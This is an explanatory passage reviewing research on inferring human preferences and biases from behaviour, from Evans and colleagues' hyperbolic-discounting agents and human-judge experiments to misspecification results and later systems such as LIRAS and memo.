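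An optimal planner would not have taken Alice's route. If she wanted donuts, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she had no reason to stop. Evans and colleagues explain the route by modeling her as a Naive hyperbolic discounter. In their model, every restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting now and regrettable afterwards.

In the book's version of the map, D1 is four steps from the start and D2 is five. The cafe is seven steps away by the short route and nine by the long one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that k = 1, a donut gives a utility of 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, and the cafe gives −10 and then 20. At the start, the cafe by the short route is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97 and D1 is worth 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33, so Alice heads for the cafe. Four steps later, she is one step from D2 and three from the cafe. The donut is now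 worth 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 and the cafe is worth −10/4 + 20/5 = 1.50, so she stops for the donut.

Beth has the same utilities but is Sophisticated, so she foresees this. The long route to the cafe is worth −10/10 + 20/11 = 0.82 to her at the start. That is less than 0.97, but she knows she wouldn't get the 0.97.

The paper then runs the inference in the other direction, with independent uniform priors on the agent's settings and no planning bound.

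In the first example, the observer knows that the agent, Alice, has accurate beliefs, and infers from her route that she is either very noisy or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past D2. With the utilities above, the cafe's delayed utility must be between about 14.3 and 20.8 to produce her route.

The second example drops the assumption of accurate beliefs. The noodle shop is closed, and Beth may not know it. She may have taken the long route to get noodles, then settled for the cafe when she found the shop shut. The route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she thought it was closed.

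Under the model, Beth's choice also fits only certain combinations of her discount rate and her liking for the cafe. If she cared little for the cafe, she would have gone straight to a donut shop, whatever her discount rate. If she cared about it a lot and discounted only mildly, she could have taken the short route without giving in.

The third example has three episodes with the same agent. One is Beth's route to the cafe. In the other two, Evans and colleagues changed the map by closing a road or adding a third donut shop, and the agent eats donuts. The model gives a probability of 0.59, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.05, that the agent prefers the cafe, even though the agent eats donuts in two of the three episodes. This probability rises when the prior makes high noise less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as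 noise, so its predictions of what the agent will do next are very uncertain.

A probability of 0.59 is too low to establish that the agent prefers the cafe. But the example shows that the most frequent choice can be a poor guide to preference once the model allows for temptation.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so the inferences can't be checked against their real preferences. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same routes, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

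In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and had seen two earlier episodes suggesting that it preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations of the route from 1 to 3. The explanations for Alice were that the donuts tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, or that the cafe was too far. The explanations for Beth were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she liked the walk, or that she wanted to try the noodle shop. People rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. The earlier episodes had made a plain preference for donuts less likely, and the raters were given the temptation explanation, although people in a pilot study had thought of it themselves.

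Unlike the first experiment, the second showed participants no earlier episodes and didn't tell them whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. The participants, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote explanations in their own words. The researchers sorted these into temptation, false belief, preference and "other", and compared how often each appeared with how well the model could explain the route under the corresponding assumption. For example, they represented "falsely believes the noodle shop is open" as the agent assigning a probability above 0.85 to the shop being open.

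For both routes, the same three explanations scored highest in the model and among the participants. This is a weak test, because the only remaining category was "other". False beliefs and preferences also scored higher than temptation, which is more informative. The model ranks them this way because temptation produces these routes only for a narrow range of utilities, whereas almost any donut lover who didn't know that D1 is open would go to D2.

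In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and judged whether the agent preferred the cafe or the donuts. The paper reports that 54 per cent (27 people) judged that it preferred the cafe, with a 95 per cent interval of ±7 points, and presents this as a majority that agrees with the model. But 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of 50, and the usual 95 per cent interval would run from about 40 to 68 per cent. If everyone had answered at random, 27 or more people would have picked the cafe about a third of the time.

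The closeness of 54 per cent to the model's 0.59 also isn't strong evidence that people reason like the model, because 54 per cent is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If fifty people each thought the cafe was 59 per cent likely and gave the likelier answer, all fifty would have chosen it. The result does count against the idea that people simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, since about half of them didn't.

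Agreement with human judges can show that a model includes the explanations people naturally think of and ranks them similarly, but not that the inferred preferences are correct. The model's designers and the judges share everyday ideas about temptation, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Human judgement is also least reliable in complicated or unfamiliar situations, where a system that inferred preferences well would be most useful. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative to agreement with human judges is a priority for further work.

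*Three anchorings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the premise that behaviour alone can't reveal both what an agent wants and how rational it is, so any method needs extra assumptions. The post proposes taking these from people's models of themselves and each other, because people very often agree about who is being irrational. On that view, the judges' answers can't independently test the model's assumptions, because they help to choose them.

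## What are the method's limits, and what has followed it?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from irrationality, which is the premise of *Three anchorings*. They then argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

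Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function, which corresponds to the utility function in the WebPPL models. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, so all the person's biases are in p. They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy π and how the environment works, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer only has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

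Any reward function will do, because there is always a planner that ignores R and returns π. Fred, who smokes every day and wishes he didn't, could be any of these people:

| What Fred wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows his habits, whatever he wants |
| To do whatever he does at each moment | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid whatever he does at each moment | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
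| To be healthy | Often gives in to cravings |
| To be unhealthy | Plans exactly as the health-loving Fred would |

All five pairs predict his smoking equally well. The usual way to choose between them is to take the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy π, so no pair's program can be much shorter than the program for π. But a few extra lines of code turn π into any of the first three rows, so those pairs are close to the minimum length. The program for the unhealthy Fred is only two minus signs longer than the one for the healthy Fred.

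The healthy Fred probably needs a longer program than the first three, although this part of the argument is informal. His planner has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the planner would have to include both effects. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and even within one person when the questions come in a different order. The result also depends on the programming language, since in some possible languages the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negation, have short programs.

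Evans and colleagues avoid these absurd answers because their prior includes only a few kinds of planner, all of which try to get what they want. In the softmax rule, the probability of an action depends on α × EU(a), so an agent with utilities −U and noise parameter −α behaves exactly like one with U and α. The WebPPL models exclude the first agent by allowing only positive values of α. If the prior gave α and −α the same probability, and likewise U and −U, the probability that the agent in the three donut episodes prefers the cafe would be 0.5 instead of 0.59, and observing more episodes would not change it.

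Behaviour helps distinguish between the planners that remain. A detour around the donut shop is evidence of a Sophisticated agent, and finishing a task at the last minute is evidence of discounting. But the prior also assumes that the person has no biases outside the list and that stopping for a donut is a mistake. Alice's preferences could equally be said to really change as she approaches the shop, so that she gets what she wants both times. Both accounts predict the same walk, but they have different implications for whether to help her avoid the donuts.

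Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative. A prior over named biases makes such assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them, but it isn't evidence that they are correct.

### When the real bias is missing

The posterior probabilities add up to one even if no agent in the prior resembles the real person, so the observer becomes confident in one or more wrong explanations. Steinhardt and Evans give several examples in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an observer that assumes they have full knowledge concludes that they wanted a walk. An observer with no model of forgetting concludes that a person who keeps forgetting their passwords enjoys resetting them.

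Adding the wrong bias to the model can also make its inferences worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

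Accurate predictions don't prevent this. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that the person likes boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the person's action on each of the first 99 days and 0.01 to what happens on day 100. Suppose a second theory has the right goal but a slightly faulty account of planning, and assigns 0.94 to each day's action. The second theory fits the data less well, so an observer who started with equal confidence in both would favour the theory with the wrong goal.

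More detailed data might help, since people who work towards a goal probably do the boring task differently from people who enjoy it. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but point out that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguists had good reasons to believe in the trees. They also note that most available data consists of short snapshots of many people rather than long records of one person, which would show a plan from start to finish.

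Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of listing them. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares gave or took away reward. Some planned optimally, while others were Naive or Sophisticated discounters, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Simulating each kind with and without softmax noise made twelve kinds in all. A neural network learned to imitate how one kind of person planned from 7,000 examples that included the rewards. It then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new grids. They scored the network by the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

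| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | Neural planner, assumes softmax noise | Neural planner, learned from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Naive | 96.1 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.7 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Naive with noise | 47.7 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9 | 79.7 | 89.5 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. However, Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planning lowered performance far more than learning raised it. Their figures support this only for people who make no random errors. For people who do, the exact planner often did very badly, and the learned one did much better. Time inconsistency had surprisingly little effect when people made no random errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that as long as a person eventually reaches the best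 square, an observer that assumes optimality can still identify that square, which is enough for a high score.

They also tested a version that had no examples with known rewards. It began with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour, and scored 86.4 per cent on average. Without the optimal starting point it scored 2.6 per cent, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. The network could learn biases only if it was given the assumption that people are roughly rational. The people were also simulated, with one fixed bias across thousands of tasks, which made learning from them much easier than learning from real people.

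Joar Skalse's post *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises a more mathematical approach, which is to work out how wrong the model of behaviour can be before the observer infers the wrong rewards, instead of trying to learn the right model.

### Inference in larger worlds

Enumeration limits how much of the world a model can include. If each of the seven squares in Shah and colleagues' grids could have one of ten values, there would be ten million reward functions, each with its own planning problem, even without any uncertainty about beliefs or biases. Someone also has to write the model by hand for each new situation.

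Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced Sequential Inverse Plan Search in 2020 to address the computational demands of inference. It infers the goals of agents with limited planning ability and updates its estimates after each action. Researchers then used language models to reduce the work of writing probabilistic models. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), GPT-3.5 translates sentences about a situation into code, and a separate program does the inference.

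Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, extended this to images. Their system, LIRAS, receives a written description, a series of pictures of someone moving around a grid, and a question about what that person wants or believes. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the description into a formal model of the environment, with the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the available actions.
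2. The same model writes the settings of the agent: its possible goals, beliefs, rewards and costs, and what it can see.
3. It then reads the pictures one grid cell at a time, and LIRAS works out which action led from each picture to the next.
4. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search computes the posterior over what the agent wants and believes, assuming softmax choices.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast model by 2025 standards, did all the translation. Ying and colleagues compared the answers with human judgements in three settings. In the first, a student walks around a campus looking for lunch, unable to see every food truck. In the second, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. In the third, players collect keys to open doors and reach a gem, under rules that vary between versions. The table shows correlations with average human judgements,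 where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judgement | LIRAS | OpenAI's o3 | LIRAS without Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Keys: each opens one door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Keys: two needed per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
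| Keys: reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Keys: open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Keys: two players cooperating | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

In the last column, Gemini wrote the same formal models but then answered the questions itself. Its poor scores show that the system needed to calculate with a good model of the situation as well as write one. The averages across all nine rows are 0.77 for LIRAS, 0.63 for o3 and 0.24 for the version without Bayesian inference. In the key games, LIRAS agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half.

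In the reusable-keys example, a single sentence changes what can be inferred about a player's goal. The player walks past some nearby keys towards one at the top right. If each key opens only one door, the player is probably heading for gem B, because the nearer keys would have been a better choice for any other gem. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens the way to gem A, so A and B become about equally likely. LIRAS and the human participants changed their answers in this way, while the other systems still chose B.

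o3 was one of the strongest models available at the time, but general models have improved a great deal since, and the gap may be different now. LIRAS also needs a lot of help. The description has to list every action and rule, the pictures have to be grids, and the system keeps generating code until it gets a version that runs.

LIRAS also doesn't model the biases. Its agents update their beliefs consistently and, apart from softmax noise, choose efficient actions, so it has no equivalent of the Naive or Sophisticated discounter. It can infer that the student didn't know where a food truck was, but it would have difficulty with the example of Alice and the donuts. Like Evans and colleagues, Ying and colleagues test only for agreement with human judges.

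### Language models that write WebPPL

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model write WebPPL programs. Their system, which they call a Model Synthesis Architecture, receives a short story about a sporting event and questions such as how strong an athlete is or who will win the next match.

Llama-3.1-70B first translates each reported result into a condition and each question into a query, using functions it hasn't defined yet. It then writes relevant background knowledge in plain English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which. Finally, it writes a WebPPL program that defines the missing functions, and rejection sampling computes the answers. The language model scores several candidates at the earlier stages and keeps the best, but the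 system takes the first final program that runs.

In the most demanding of three experiments, people added their own details to the stories. One athlete had taken an energy drink, so the generated program multiplied their pulling strength by 1.3. Another had pulled a shoulder muscle, which should have reduced their strength in every later match. The programs often got this wrong until Wong and colleagues supplied a library of functions for reasoning about time.

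The generated programs' answers were closer to human judgements than those Llama gave directly or after reasoning in words, and the difference was largest in this third experiment. The programs generally matched people about as well as people matched each other, but the human answers varied a lot and only 20 people judged the third set of stories. In the first two experiments, Wong and colleagues also compared the programs with hand-written models of each sport. But Llama was the only language model in the comparisons, so they did not test the programs against the leading reasoning models of the time.

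These stories are about strength and effort, not preferences. Still, the approach could help with biases that researchers have not thought to include. Given a description of someone who forgets passwords, a language model could add forgetting to the program. But a program that runs may still describe the person wrongly. The language model learns what is relevant from human writing, so it would bring in normative assumptions too, in a form that is harder to inspect than a short list of biases.

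In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) check generated programs against data. A language model is given ten human demonstrations of a task and writes a POMDP that specifies how the world starts, how it changes, what the agent observes and which outcomes earn reward. It then revises any part that gives zero probability to something that happened. In simulated tests, the resulting plans matched or beat those of every other method compared, except an oracle given the true model. The test for revision is lenient, since a program that gives every possible outcome a tiny probability would pass. The system learns how a task works but doesn't try to infer the demonstrators' biases.

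Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use generated programs to train language models. They produced 14,912 stories with 59,633 questions, computed the answers by probabilistic inference, and trained two small models to reproduce the full distributions. Training brought the models much closer to the programs' answers on new kinds of story, and also closer to human judgements. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was further from the programs' answers than one of the small models was before training. However, the scoring method counts the programs' answers as correct, so some of Gemini's errors may be reasonable answers under different assumptions.

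Zhang and colleagues followed Wong and colleagues' method but replaced WebPPL with Pyro, a Python library, because language models are generally better at writing Python. On matching stories, the two sets of programs gave very similar answers.

### The state of the tools

WebPPL has hardly changed for years. Its latest release, version 0.9.15, dates from April 2019, according to GitPedia's *Webppl*. An April 2024 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last code change to October 2020. People were still discussing the language on its mailing list, *webppl dev*, in early 2024. The frozen copy that runs the examples on agentmodels.org includes *webppl-agents*. According to GitPedia, anyone rebuilding that copy should expect to need an old version of Node, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The SatisfIA project has adapted *webppl-agents* for agents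 that try to meet an aspiration instead of maximising utility.

The closest successor is memo, a language designed for models of people reasoning about each other. Chandra, Chen and colleagues built it because such models are confusing to write and slow to run (*A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, 2025). In memo, programmers state directly what someone knows, thinks, wants or chooses, instead of nesting one `Infer` inside another as they would in WebPPL, and a POMDP solver takes 15 lines. The language then turns the model into operations on whole arrays of numbers, which run quickly on graphics processors. Its developers report on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, that some models became a third as long and ran 3,000 times faster.

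Specialisation also makes memo less general. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) treat this restriction as a hypothesis. They propose that memo's vocabulary and rules are a model of how adults understand other minds, and that a simpler version that cannot represent false beliefs could model how a three-year-old does.
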